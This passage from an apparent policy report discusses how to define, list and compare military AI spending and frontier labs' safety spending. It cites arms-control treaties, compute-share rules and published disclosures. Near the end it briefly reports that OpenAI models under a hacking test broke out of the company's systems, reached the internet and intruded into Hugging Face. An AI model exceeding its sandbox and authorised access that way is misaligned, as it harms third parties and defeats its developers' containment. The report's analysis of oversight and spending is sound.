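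The line would need limits, such as covering only sites where the armed forces rent capacity, or where the state has paid a subsidy or holds a specific right to take over. Exempting sites below a size threshold would avoid the kind of work the Swedish delegation did. To report the capacity, a government would still need information from private companies, and it would need legal power to collect it because some would resist.

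A ministry might also use the separate line to hide military spending, for example by labelling a targeting centre general infrastructure to lower its military total. Drafters could guard against this by putting the burden of proof on the state here too, so that anything the armed forces paid for stays in the total by default. The National Security Investment Fund would then start in the American military total, and the Pentagon would have to justify excluding each power line.

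## Drawing up a list of AI items

A list helps officials recognise items that might count, which they must do before they can apply apportionment or another rule for mixed items. Drafters can base a list on the bodies that spend the money, the budget programmes it comes from, the types of equipment it buys, its declared purpose, or the size of the payment. Governments can get round each of these criteria, and the criteria go out of date at different speeds.

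### Five ways to build a list

The simplest kind of list names spending bodies. Whatever the defence ministry, the intelligence services and the military research agencies spend on AI counts, and an auditor can check it quickly because each body keeps its own accounts. A government can get round the list by having another body pay, such as a civilian agency that buys cloud capacity for the whole state. The list can also miss a large share of spending when nobody is hiding anything. A United Nations guide for officials (2015) includes an example adapted from Germany's return on biological defence research in 2011. Germany reported about 9.1 million euros from its defence ministry and 5.9 million from its health ministry, so a list naming only the defence ministry would have missed about two-fifths of the money. Such lists also go out of date when governments reorganise, as when Maven's imagery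 work changed agencies. Drafters can reduce both problems by including successor bodies and anyone who pays on a listed body's behalf.

If drafters name budget programmes instead, readers can trace every figure to a published page. But the government being checked also names its own budget lines, so an official who wants a smaller AI figure can pay for a targeting model from a line headed "sensor upgrades". Programme lists also go out of date fastest, because budgets change every year. A list based on the headings in the Pentagon's budget overview for fiscal 2026 would have had no entry for the AI Arsenal, which appeared a year later.

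Equipment is easier to count than programmes, because an inspector can see a drone or a rack of chips. But a ministry can keep equipment off a list by renting it, or by buying more chips that run just below the listed speed. Equipment lists also go out of date as the needs of dangerous work change. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states describe their maximum-containment laboratories, which are built for the most dangerous germs. Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, most of them from national delegations, for *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024). Several pointed out that much high-consequence research can be done in laboratories with less containment. Interviewees also said that researchers can now do on a small scale what once required large amounts of a germ, so floor space and staff numbers reveal less than they did. An AI list that named only large clusters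 would have the same weakness once engineers could fit a good targeting model on a drone's own chip.

A list of purposes would include choosing targets, steering weapons and analysing intercepted messages. It would go out of date slowly, since armies will want to choose targets whatever the technology. But the ministry describes its own purposes, so it could leave a program that ranks targets out of its report by calling it "decision support", unless someone compares the description with the program.

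Drafters can also list everything above a certain size, such as AI contracts worth more than 10 million dollars. This saves a lot of work, but a ministry could split a contract for 24 million into three of 8 million. Computing jobs would also drop off the list as chip prices fall. The cost threshold in California's vetoed bill had the same weakness. Drafters could solve most of these problems by adding together all contracts with one supplier and adjusting the threshold for prices each year.

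The methods work better together. Purpose can decide what counts, while the bodies, programmes and equipment show an auditor where to look.

### Named chemicals under a general rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines purpose and names in this way. Because some poisons also have industrial uses and chemists were likely to make new ones, its drafters wrote a definition that names no chemical. Article II, reproduced by ASSET, a European project on science and society, covers all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them. It exempts those intended for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A pesticide ingredient that a state stockpiles to gas an enemy is therefore a chemical weapon even if it is on no list.

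The treaty's annex lists the chemicals in three schedules. The OPCW, which implements the treaty, says in its *Annex on Chemicals* that the schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that the drafters chose the chemicals by toxicity, history of use in war and commercial usefulness. Verification also covers factories that make certain organic chemicals not on any schedule. The schedules therefore help inspectors decide where to look, and choosing an unlisted poison gives a state no legal protection.

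A similar rule for AI would count all AI spending intended for the armed forces' use, and a ministry that claimed a civilian purpose would have to show that the type and amount of spending fitted it. For example, a ministry could not plausibly claim that it bought 5,000 AI chips to run its payroll, because ordinary servers can handle the payroll for 200,000 soldiers. This test works well for chips because an auditor can count them, but quantity is little help with software, since one copy of a targeting model can serve a whole army. The auditor would have to judge software by its type, for example by asking why a program for civilian use was trained on pictures of tanks.

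The chemical treaty's *Annex on Chemicals* also sets criteria for adding chemicals. For the strictest schedule, states consider whether anyone has developed or used the chemical as a weapon, whether its structure is closely related to that of a listed chemical, and whether they can expect similar properties. They can therefore list a variant before anyone uses it. An AI list could similarly count a program that did the same job as a listed one, whatever its maker called it. This is harder to apply because an accountant cannot tell what a model does from an invoice the way a chemist can analyse a sample.

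A test based on behaviour would help decide which weapons to list. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) proposes closer oversight of any system that meets two criteria. First, the system must need machine learning to function, in a way that brings risks peculiar to AI, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places. Second, it must use machine learning to help select targets or apply force, which includes advising a human who makes the decision. An auditor could check whether a system needs machine learning by asking whether it would still do its job with the model removed. The second criterion would cover the "decision support" program because it includes advice.

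The proposal is meant for regulators, and it is too narrow to define military AI spending as a whole because it leaves out payroll, repairs and most intelligence work. It suits the entry for targeting software better. Its table of real systems is looser than its criteria, since the table covers systems with "unmanned or AI-centered capabilities". The table also relies on public information from 2019 to 2024, so a reporting rule that copied its list of systems would already need updating.

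An AI list also needs a rule for old equipment. Simmons-Edler and colleagues treat the Israeli Harpy, a munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar, as a conventional autonomous weapon because its simple tracking behaves predictably. The chemical treaty, in the copy published by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, defines old weapons as those produced before 1925, or between 1925 and 1946 if they have since deteriorated. An AI list could likewise exclude automatic weapons designed before a certain year. A weapon would have to lose this exemption when an army installed a modern AI model in it.

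### The biological weapons questionnaire

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. A support unit with four posts helps its 189 member states, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Since 1987 states have exchanged yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, to reduce suspicion about their biological work. In 1991 they added a section on biological defence research to these reports.

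That part is closer to a questionnaire than a list. A state declares whether it has a biodefence research programme, and sends a null report if it has none. If it has one or more, it gives each programme's objectives, total funding and funding sources, the share of that funding spent by contractors and other outside facilities, and a summary of their work. It also completes a separate form for each facility that devotes "a substantial proportion of its resources" to the programme, covering laboratory space, staff, and funding for research, development and testing. For a shared facility, the state reports only the biodefence portion.

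Most of these questions would suit AI research, where a total alone would not show whether soldiers, universities or companies did the work. In the German example, the defence ministry spent about 13 per cent outside its own institutes, while the health ministry spent less than 1 per cent outside. The example also shows that reported spending does not always match the form's categories. The health ministry's 5.9 million euros covered a whole centre, which also prepares for imported cases of rare diseases. One military institute divided its 5 million euros among research, development, testing, and education and training, which has no line on the form.

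More states now send the returns. In *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (United Nations, 2025), a briefing transcript, the head of the support unit reported that a record 113 states, about 60 per cent of the members, filed in 2024. The number that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. The unit largely credits outreach, which included 55 training events since 2022. But only 63 states had filed in each of the previous six years.

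These totals are a poor measure of how fully states answer. A state counts as having filed if it ticks "nothing to declare" or sends only some of the forms, so fewer than 113 may have given a figure for biodefence funding. Many of the experts who spoke to Shearer and colleagues worried about missing or inaccurate information. Some suspected certain states of deliberate omissions, but others pointed to honest causes, such as different ideas of what qualifies as biodefence. The treaty has no formal process for reviewing returns and asking states about gaps, and states disagree about whether they have to file.

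Few people outside government can check the returns either. In 2023 only 31 of 104 were public, and in 2025 about 65 per cent of those received by mid-August were restricted to member states. The support unit polled about 60 officials at a workshop in 2024, and only 7 per cent regularly looked at other countries' returns, while 29 per cent never did. The poll was small and informal, but it fits the complaint that nobody has the job of analysing the returns. An AI questionnaire would probably attract more returns if states received help with it, but better answers would also require someone with the authority to send questions back to states.

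### Adding items and ignoring small ones

The League of Nations committee called its main list "not exhaustive" but set strict rules for its list of subsidies to arms firms, because it expected disputes over them. Drafters of an AI list could combine the two approaches. Software changes quickly, so the list of software items should be open to additions. State shareholdings in AI companies involve large sums and change form less often, so a closed list of them would leave less to dispute.

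Someone still has to add new items, which can be slow when all members must agree, as they must for the biological forms. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), states expanded the forms in 1991, could not agree on revisions in 2006, and in 2011 adopted lighter forms and dropped one measure. They had made no further changes by August 2025, when they discussed the subject. Ireland supported a regular review, possibly every five years, while Iran opposed a new channel for updating the forms. Russia wanted states to report their military biological work in other countries, but several of the experts in Shearer and colleagues' study thought that proposal was politically motivated.

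An AI list would be useless after fourteen years without a change. One solution is to let a small technical committee add items each year that do the same job as something already listed. The additions would take effect unless enough states objected within, say, 90 days. Changing the general definition would still need a full conference. When the list changes, each state should also report one year's figures under both the old and new lists. Otherwise a country that had always paid for data labelling would appear to increase its military AI spending in the year the committee added labelling.

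A list also needs a minimum amount, below which officials can ignore an item. The precedent is the Swedish test, in which the defence spending of rifle clubs, the Red Cross and similar bodies came to only 0.2 per cent of Sweden's total. But the League committee exempted these bodies by type and did not set a minimum amount. It still counted gifts to the armed forces, such as the sums that two Soviet associations paid to the Red Army.

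A reporting floor based only on money can leave out weapons. Malta's military spending return for 1992, published by the United Nations, included five Bird-Dog aircraft bought for a nominal 2,000 lira. The return covered about 7 million lira of spending, so a floor of 0.2 per cent, or about 14,000 lira, would have excluded the aircraft. AI companies could create the same problem by offering a ministry their models for a token price in the hope of later contracts. The floor should therefore not apply to weapons or targeting software, and officials should report the number of users when the price is nominal.

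### An illustrative schedule

The table below illustrates how a defence ministry with a budget of 20 billion dollars might calculate a military AI total. No treaty or government uses this table. The full cost of "listed" items counts towards the total, but only the AI share of "apportioned" items does. Items "reported separately" appear on their own lines outside the AI total. Spending left out of the AI total stays in the ministry's ordinary military total.

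| Item | Treatment | Why | Counted, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software | Listed | It helps choose whom or what to attack | 50 of 50 |
| Classified cluster used only by the armed forces | Listed, as one figure | The site has no civilian users, and one figure protects secrets | 120 of 120 |
| Labelling of drone images | Listed | The ministry needs the images to train military models | 10 of 10 |
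| Commercial model adapted for intelligence analysts | Listed | Both the subscription and the adaptation serve a military task | 15 of 15 |
| Defence ministry grant to a university for recognising vehicles from the air | Listed | The funder's main aim is military | 5 of 5 |
| Drone autonomy | Apportioned | The software and onboard chips count, but the airframe does not | 45 of 300 |
| Rented cloud capacity | Apportioned by chip time | The same chips run AI and ordinary office programs | 24 of 40 |
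| A contractor's own AI research | Apportioned | Only the part charged to government contracts counts | 6 of 10 |
| General chatbot for staff | Reported separately | Civilian offices buy the same product, but its use can change | 0 of 9 |
| Right to take over a commercial data centre in war | Reported separately, in chips | It adds capacity without a payment | No payment |
| Science ministry grant to a university for general image recognition | Left out | The funder's main aim is civilian | 0 of 4 |
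| A private developer's cost of training a general model | Left out | The army pays through its subscription | 0 of 900 |

The AI total is 275 million dollars. The drone entry affects it most, because counting whole drones would raise it to 530 million. Some sellers will refuse to give a separate price for the software. In those cases, the ministry could report the whole drone on a separate line to keep an unexplained estimate out of the total.

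The office chatbot entry is the easiest to abuse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' table lists Defense Llama, a Scale AI system, for command, targeting and writing reports. If a ministry bought a similar tool for all its staff, an official could enter it as an office chatbot. The targeting entry should therefore take priority. Once officers use the chatbot to draw up target lists, the ministry would have to add the cost of that use to the total.

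A government could also lower its total by moving the defence ministry's university grant to the science ministry. Drafters could partly prevent this by counting any grant whose topic the armed forces chose or whose results they had a special right to use.

The schedule also shows that a floor depends on the total it is measured against. A floor of 0.2 per cent of the whole defence budget would be 40 million dollars. The labelling, the adapted model, the defence grant, the cloud capacity and the contractor's research would all fall below it, reducing the AI total by 60 million dollars, or 22 per cent. A floor of 0.2 per cent of the AI total would be 550,000 dollars and would exclude none of these items.

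## Two meanings of safety-relevant spending

When a company reports "safety-relevant" AI spending, it can mean either safety spending or risk-relevant spending. Safety spending is money, staff time or compute used to prevent harm from AI systems. Risk-relevant spending pays for developing the systems that could cause the harm. For example, paying researchers to look for signs of deception inside a model is safety spending, while the cost of training the model, which is usually far larger, is risk-relevant spending.

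Either figure can change without the other changing. Suppose two companies report the following sums, in billions of dollars. Capability research is work that makes models more powerful.

| Company and year | Safety research | Capability research | Safety as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, first year | 0.3 | 5 | 5.7% |
| Company A, second year | 0.6 | 12 | 4.8% |
| Company B, first year | 0.3 | 5 | 5.7% |
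| Company B, second year | 0.3 | 3 | 9.1% |

Company A can truthfully announce that it doubled its safety spending, although it also spent more than twice as much on capability research. Company B has no new safety spending to announce, but it cancelled a large training run. A regulator who wants to know whether a developer can test its next model properly needs the figures for safety spending, while governments that have agreed to slow the development of dangerous systems need the figures for capability spending.

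A rise in the safety share does not show whether capability research's share has changed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. If the developer takes extra safety compute from customers, capability research keeps its share and every new capability arrives on the same date as before. If it takes the same amount from capability research, the reported safety share rises equally, but progress slows.

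### Money, staff and compute

A share of the whole budget would be the most complete measure of safety spending, because it covers salaries, compute and outside contracts. It still misses costs that are not payments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, relays an exchange between the critic Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin's complaints included enormous compute deals and heavy spending on speeding up AI research, while Amodei's own list included strict filtering of biological requests and a delay to the Mythos model. A delay can cost a company a lot of revenue without appearing as spending in its budget.

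Staff numbers are easier for outsiders to estimate. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprinted Bloomberg column, cites a count by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was about 3 per cent of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

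Glass.ai included fellows on temporary contracts and people who report software flaws for a reward, which raises the count. But it could easily have missed engineers who do safety work without mentioning it online. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number, and that safety work is part of what all its key teams do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called their figures too low, and all three declined to supply better ones. The 11,000 presumably include sales and office staff, so the share among researchers alone would be higher.

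Headcount is also a poor measure when an engineer spends two days a week on safety. Chan and colleagues propose measuring automation with software that tracks how researchers divide their time. A company could use the same records to apportion salaries between safety and other work, though it would have to address employees' privacy concerns.

Anthropic chose to publish the share of its compute that goes to safety. In September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures on how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it allocates compute. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was about 12 per cent for research that AI itself carried out.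 The company called the figures conservative because it counted work that equally advanced safety and capability as capability work.

A single week is a weak sample of how much research compute a developer gives to safety. If safety normally gets 10 of every 100 chip-hours of research, and a big training run doubles research compute for two weeks, the share falls to 5 per cent even though safety research gets as many chip-hours as before. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also acknowledges that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute.

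News reports changed the meaning of the figure within a day. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 per cent of the company's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* described it the same way. Both left out that the share was of research compute, and both described safety research as monitoring. Research is only part of a developer's compute, so if it took 70 per cent of the total, 6 per cent of research compute would be 4.2 per cent of all compute.

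*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes an illustrative disclosure that shows more ways to choose a denominator. Its imaginary company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research, 4 per cent for other research, 19 per cent to serve customers, and 4 per cent for classifiers that watch for misuse. Another 2 per cent serves customers whose conversations are later used in training, and 7 per cent is idle. If all the other research is safety research, the company could report a safety share of 4 per cent of all compute or 6 per cent of research compute. If it also counts the classifiers, it could report 8 per cent of all compute or nearly 9 per cent of the compute in use. All four figures are correct, so a form has to specify both the numerator and the denominator.

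### Counting publications

Outsiders who cannot see companies' budgets or chips can count the papers those companies publish. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They checked the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the three companies. They found 80 papers relevant to building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each to the one category that fit best.

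| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's preferences, even where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Improve behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 |
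| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and inhibit attempts to gain power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems with safety guarantees, such as formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create small examples of bad behaviour to test remedies on | 1 |

Two further categories, safety among interacting AI systems and control of models that may be working against their developers, had no papers. The study describes how the companies' published safety work was distributed, which helps a funder looking for gaps. It doesn't measure how much safety work they did, because it doesn't count their other research and leaves out work they kept private or published in another form. Companies may keep some safety work private because, as Delaney and colleagues mention, a method that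 makes models safer can also make them more capable, so publishing it could help competitors. The study is also more than two years old, and the companies' priorities may have changed since.

A later count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), compared safety with other research. It covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A Gemini language model used each title to estimate the probability that the work concerned safety, capability or something else. The analyst then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. Anthropic's share fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly.

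The method counts a front-page blog post and an entry in a paper index equally, and a title is weak evidence of what a project did. It also missed many Anthropic safety posts, because the company publishes them on a separate site for its alignment researchers. Companies rarely publish the work that improves their best models, so the share depends heavily on what else they choose to announce.

The share can therefore fall even as safety work increases. If a company publishes 20 posts in one year, 12 of them on safety, and 60 the next, 24 of them on safety, the share drops from 60 to 40 per cent while the number of safety posts doubles. The analyst acknowledged that Anthropic's product teams may just be posting more, but still concluded that the company's reputation for safety mostly dates from 2023, which is a stronger claim than a count of titles can support.

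### OpenAI's 20 per cent

The best-known promise about safety compute dates from July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment. Its task was to find ways to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

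OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker report that the team got only around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

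The size of the shortfall is hard to establish because the wording of OpenAI's promise was vague. "Secured to date" fixed the base at July 2023, so OpenAI promised a set amount of compute, which would shrink as a share of its total as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 million chip-hours by then and used 100, 200, 400 and 800 million in the next four years. The promise would come to 20 million hours, or 1.3 per cent of everything the company used. Many readers probably took it to mean 20 per cent of each year's compute, which would come to 300 million hours. "Secured" could also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

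The timing was just as vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20 per cent a year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. If Gan's model is right, leaving most of the compute until the end would be a poor way to keep the promise, because safety knowledge that a developer gains early protects against more of the later danger.

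OpenAI also promised the compute for a problem, not to a particular team. It expected "many teams to contribute" and said that its safety work on current models was additional. The company could argue that other teams' work counted and that the four years do not end until July 2027. This defence is weak because the team was OpenAI's main effort on the problem and lasted less than a year. But only a record of chip-hours by project could settle the question, and OpenAI did not promise one.

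OpenAI has since published another 20 per cent figure, with a different meaning. By August 2026, it had paused some training of its most advanced models and estimated how much extra compute its new safety monitoring required (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The Russian outlet Profile, in *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, reported that the overhead is 20 per cent of the compute the monitored models use. If those models took a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring would take 2 per cent. A reader who equated the new 20 per cent figure with the 2023 promise would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had kept it.

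### Calls for a fixed share

Several people have proposed minimum shares for the whole industry. Gan cites a 2024 article by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants minimum shares of compute to go to customers and to safety research that outsiders can inspect. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post (ptd, 2026), proposes that a quarter of compute go to safety once models score 205 on ECI, an index of AI capability. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of the Binance theft in October 2026, scored 169 on that index.

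The table applies these rules to a hypothetical developer that spends 6.5 billion dollars a year on research compute, 1.5 billion on research staff and 2 billion on compute for customers. For OpenAI's rule, the table assumes that the developer had secured one year's compute when it made the promise.

| Rule | Base, billions of dollars | Safety spending required, billions a year |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the research budget | 8 | 2.7 |
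| A quarter of all compute | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| A quarter of research compute | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| A fifth of compute already secured, spread evenly over four years | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The quarter requires about five times as much money as OpenAI's fifth, though it looks only slightly stricter. The rules also define safety differently. "Ethical use" could cover work on bias or privacy, which OpenAI kept separate from its promise.

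None of the numbers is based on an estimate of how much safety research the world needs. ptd took 25 per cent as the midpoint of the 20 to 30 per cent of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety. The comparison is loose, because a reactor's safety equipment is part of a proven design, while AI researchers are still looking for methods that work. But a company can plan for a definite number with a definite trigger.

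Safety spending set as a share of compute grows with the company's computing power, unlike a fixed sum. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 per cent provides twice as much compute for safety research after half a year. Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also makes models more capable. In the model, early safety work at their customers' expense could cut developers' chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or from 25 per cent to 14 per cent. Gan took the starting figures from a scenario, so the results show how such a rule could work but do not forecast its effects.

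### What companies disclose in 2026

Companies describe their safety work in much more detail than they measure it. Anthropic publishes a safety roadmap with goals and dates. In May 2026 it moved the deadline for one group of ambitious security projects from May to September because it had put the resources into a different goal. Readers can see which goal got priority, but not how many people or chips Anthropic moved.

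In September 2026, in the same week as Anthropic's figures, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. In November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These assessors may learn a good deal about whether the safeguards work, but the announced subjects do not include OpenAI's spending on them.

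The law adds little information about safety spending. Several US states require companies to describe their safety practices publicly, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes, but these descriptions don't have to include spending figures. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, which has to consider the interests of society as well as shareholders. It must publish a yearly report on its benefits to society, but according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, the board decides what goes into it.

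Under the White House accord on AI, a set of voluntary commitments, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, Reuters reported that month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These terms do not require companies to report their safety spending, so auditors have no such figure to check unless the standards add one. An auditor could confirm that a safety team exists without assessing how many people it has.

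### Research that serves both purposes

Any form that asks for a figure needs a rule for work that makes models both safer and more useful. Delaney and colleagues say there is no clear boundary between the two. The rule can depend on the work's purpose, as in the OECD's approach to research budgets, or on whether the company would have done the work anyway for commercial or legal reasons. These two tests often classify the same work differently.

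Training a model to follow instructions began as safety research. Delaney and colleagues note that the main method, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it on the ratings, also makes the model more helpful. The method falls in their largest category, which contains 39 per cent of the papers. A company could honestly describe the purpose of this training as safety, but it would have done most of the work anyway, because customers will not pay for a chatbot that does not follow instructions. The fairest amount to report is the added cost of safety, such as the cost of extra training to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. The League of Nations similarly counted only the cost of strengthening a merchant ship's deck.

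Interpretability has a better claim to count as safety-relevant spending. Its researchers want to find harmful goals that a model's answers do not reveal, and the work has less immediate commercial value. But engineers could use the same tools to find out why a model fails at arithmetic and fix it. Governments are also considering rules that would require AI decisions to be explainable, which would give companies a legal reason to do the research. Compute figures tend to understate interpretability research because progress does not require the largest models.

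Security spending is hard to divide between safety and commercial purposes, because guarding a model against theft both keeps it from hostile governments and protects the company's most valuable property. A company could report its whole security budget under the purpose test, but under the other test it could report only what it spends beyond what commercial self-interest justifies, and nobody knows that amount. An auditor might estimate that amount by comparing the company with software firms of similar size, but few of them hold anything as dangerous.

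Tests of dangerous abilities measure progress as well as safety. A developer runs them to decide whether a model is safe to release, but a set of hacking problems also shows engineers how good the model is at finding software flaws, a skill the developer can sell to defenders. The tests can also cause harm. Profile reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test of hacking ability found weaknesses in the company's own systems, reached the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A developer that pays to clean up after such a test would report more safety spending than one that had isolated its test properly.

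Companies, like ministries, can manipulate the purpose test by describing a project's purpose to suit the figure they want. The "would it be done anyway" test is harder to manipulate this way, but it requires guessing what a company would have done in other circumstances. It could also make reported safety spending fall as the rules became stricter, because every company would run a safety test anyway once a law made it compulsory. A developer whose staff would insist on safety work whatever the law said could report the lowest figure.

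Very little research passes the test when it is applied strictly. Delaney and colleagues judged companies' motives by asking whether research would help their reputation, satisfy regulators or make their products more useful. They named three categories that had few or no papers and where they did not expect these incentives to grow much: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Counting only those categories would keep 3 of the 80 papers. The number is low partly because of how they chose the categories, but also because much safety research serves a company's interests too. The test is more useful for deciding what governments and charities should fund than for adding up what companies spend.

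Companies can avoid some of these judgements by publishing a fixed convention for mixed work. Suppose 100 units of research compute were divided as follows: 4 went to projects that helped only safety, 3 to projects that mainly helped safety, 5 to projects that helped safety and capability equally, and 88 to capability research. Anthropic's published convention counts the equal cases as capability, so it would apparently give a safety share of 7 per cent. Dean and Larsen would count any work that benefits capability as capability research, which leaves 4 per cent. A company that counted everything with some safety benefit would report 12 per cent.

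Dean and Larsen chose the strict rule because they want to verify a slowdown in capability research. Wrongly excluding a safety project does little harm to that goal, but counting a capability project as safety defeats the agreement. Their remaining category is therefore "non-capabilities" research, which is not the same as safety research, so regulators should not treat it as a measure of safety effort. They suggest that companies also publish descriptions of about 30 projects from this category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute, to show what the label covers.

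### Who reports risk-relevant spending

A rule on risk-relevant spending must first identify the developers it covers. The usual test is a compute threshold, such as the European or Californian figures for a single training run. Once a company crosses the threshold, its report should cover its research as well as the model that triggered the duty. That research includes the work of AI agents, and customers' conversations if the company trains on them. Counting those conversations raises the share of compute that Dean and Larsen's imaginary company devotes to capability from 64 to 66 per cent.

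Thresholds need regular revision because dangerous abilities become cheaper to build. Anthropic has proposed a legal framework that imposes duties on "Covered Developers" and requires a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. A reporting rule could use the same list, so companies would not have to work out their status under two tests.

Outsiders can already name most of the companies such a rule would cover. Epoch AI estimates how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence group and SpaceX's AI business use for research and for serving customers, whoever owns the chips. It put OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at around 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025. But a rule limited to these five would miss any models that other developers train on the rest of the world's AI compute, which is probably more than half of the total.

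Under a size threshold, small developers would report nothing. This is mostly reasonable for general models, because the largest training runs tend to produce the most capable systems, but less so for specialised work. A laboratory could train a model on the genetics of viruses with a tiny fraction of the compute used for a large language model, and a biosecurity official might worry about it more. A company could also download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its internal numbers, and cheaply remove its safeguards. The original developer's report would include the training but not the modification. Drafters could add a short list of dangerous subjects on which developers must report work of any size.

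Open projects raise a different problem, since there may be no company to send the form to. Suppose 40 universities and volunteer groups each contribute 3 per cent of a threshold's worth of compute to one model. Together they exceed the threshold by a fifth, though each is far below it. The rule would have to apply to the project and make one participant, perhaps whoever publishes the model, responsible for collecting the figures. A covered company could exploit the same gap by paying an outside group to run its experiments. Dean and Larsen list outside compute among the loopholes that worry them most, and recommend that a company's disclosure state explicitly that it is not using any in this way.

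## Comparing and checking reported figures

The League of Nations Technical Committee advised against ranking countries by their reported totals. It concluded in 1933 that comparing countries' spending could not give an exact idea of the relative size of their armaments, but that comparing one country's statements from year to year could provide very useful information about changes in its forces. The League's commission on defence spending adopted both conclusions unanimously, although the delegations disagreed about much else that spring.

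### Why totals cannot rank armies

Pay was a large obstacle to comparing military spending. A volunteer army has to offer wages that attract recruits, whereas a conscript army can pay very little. A government that shortens conscription too far may spend more, because it has to hire civilians for office work and professionals to train recruits. Soldiers' food, clothing and housing also cost more in countries with a higher standard of living.

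The committee members expected weapons prices to vary less, because a manufacturer that pays high wages can make up for them with large orders and good organisation. But prices differed even within one country. Two torpedo boats from the Portsmouth dockyard cost Britain about £226 a ton, and two from the private firm Vickers about £200. The country that spent more was also not necessarily stronger, because a country with little industry had to keep expensive stocks of weapons, while an industrial country could wait and make them quickly. The totals would not have covered quite the same things either, since some states needed exceptions to the rules for filling in the form.

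Exchange rates made comparison even harder. The committee imagined that Britain spent £100 million and France 12.5 billion francs in each of two successive years, during which Britain left the gold standard. Prices inside both countries hardly moved, so each army could buy about as much in the second year as in the first. Yet British spending would have fallen by 25 per cent in dollars, and French spending would have risen by 38.6 per cent in pounds.

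Barberis, the Italian member, entered a reservation. He thought it would be worthwhile to compare two countries if their currencies had kept the same relative purchasing power, their armies had roughly the same organisation, and their soldiers lived about equally well. Without these similarities, an analyst could still learn something by working out how much of the gap each difference explained.

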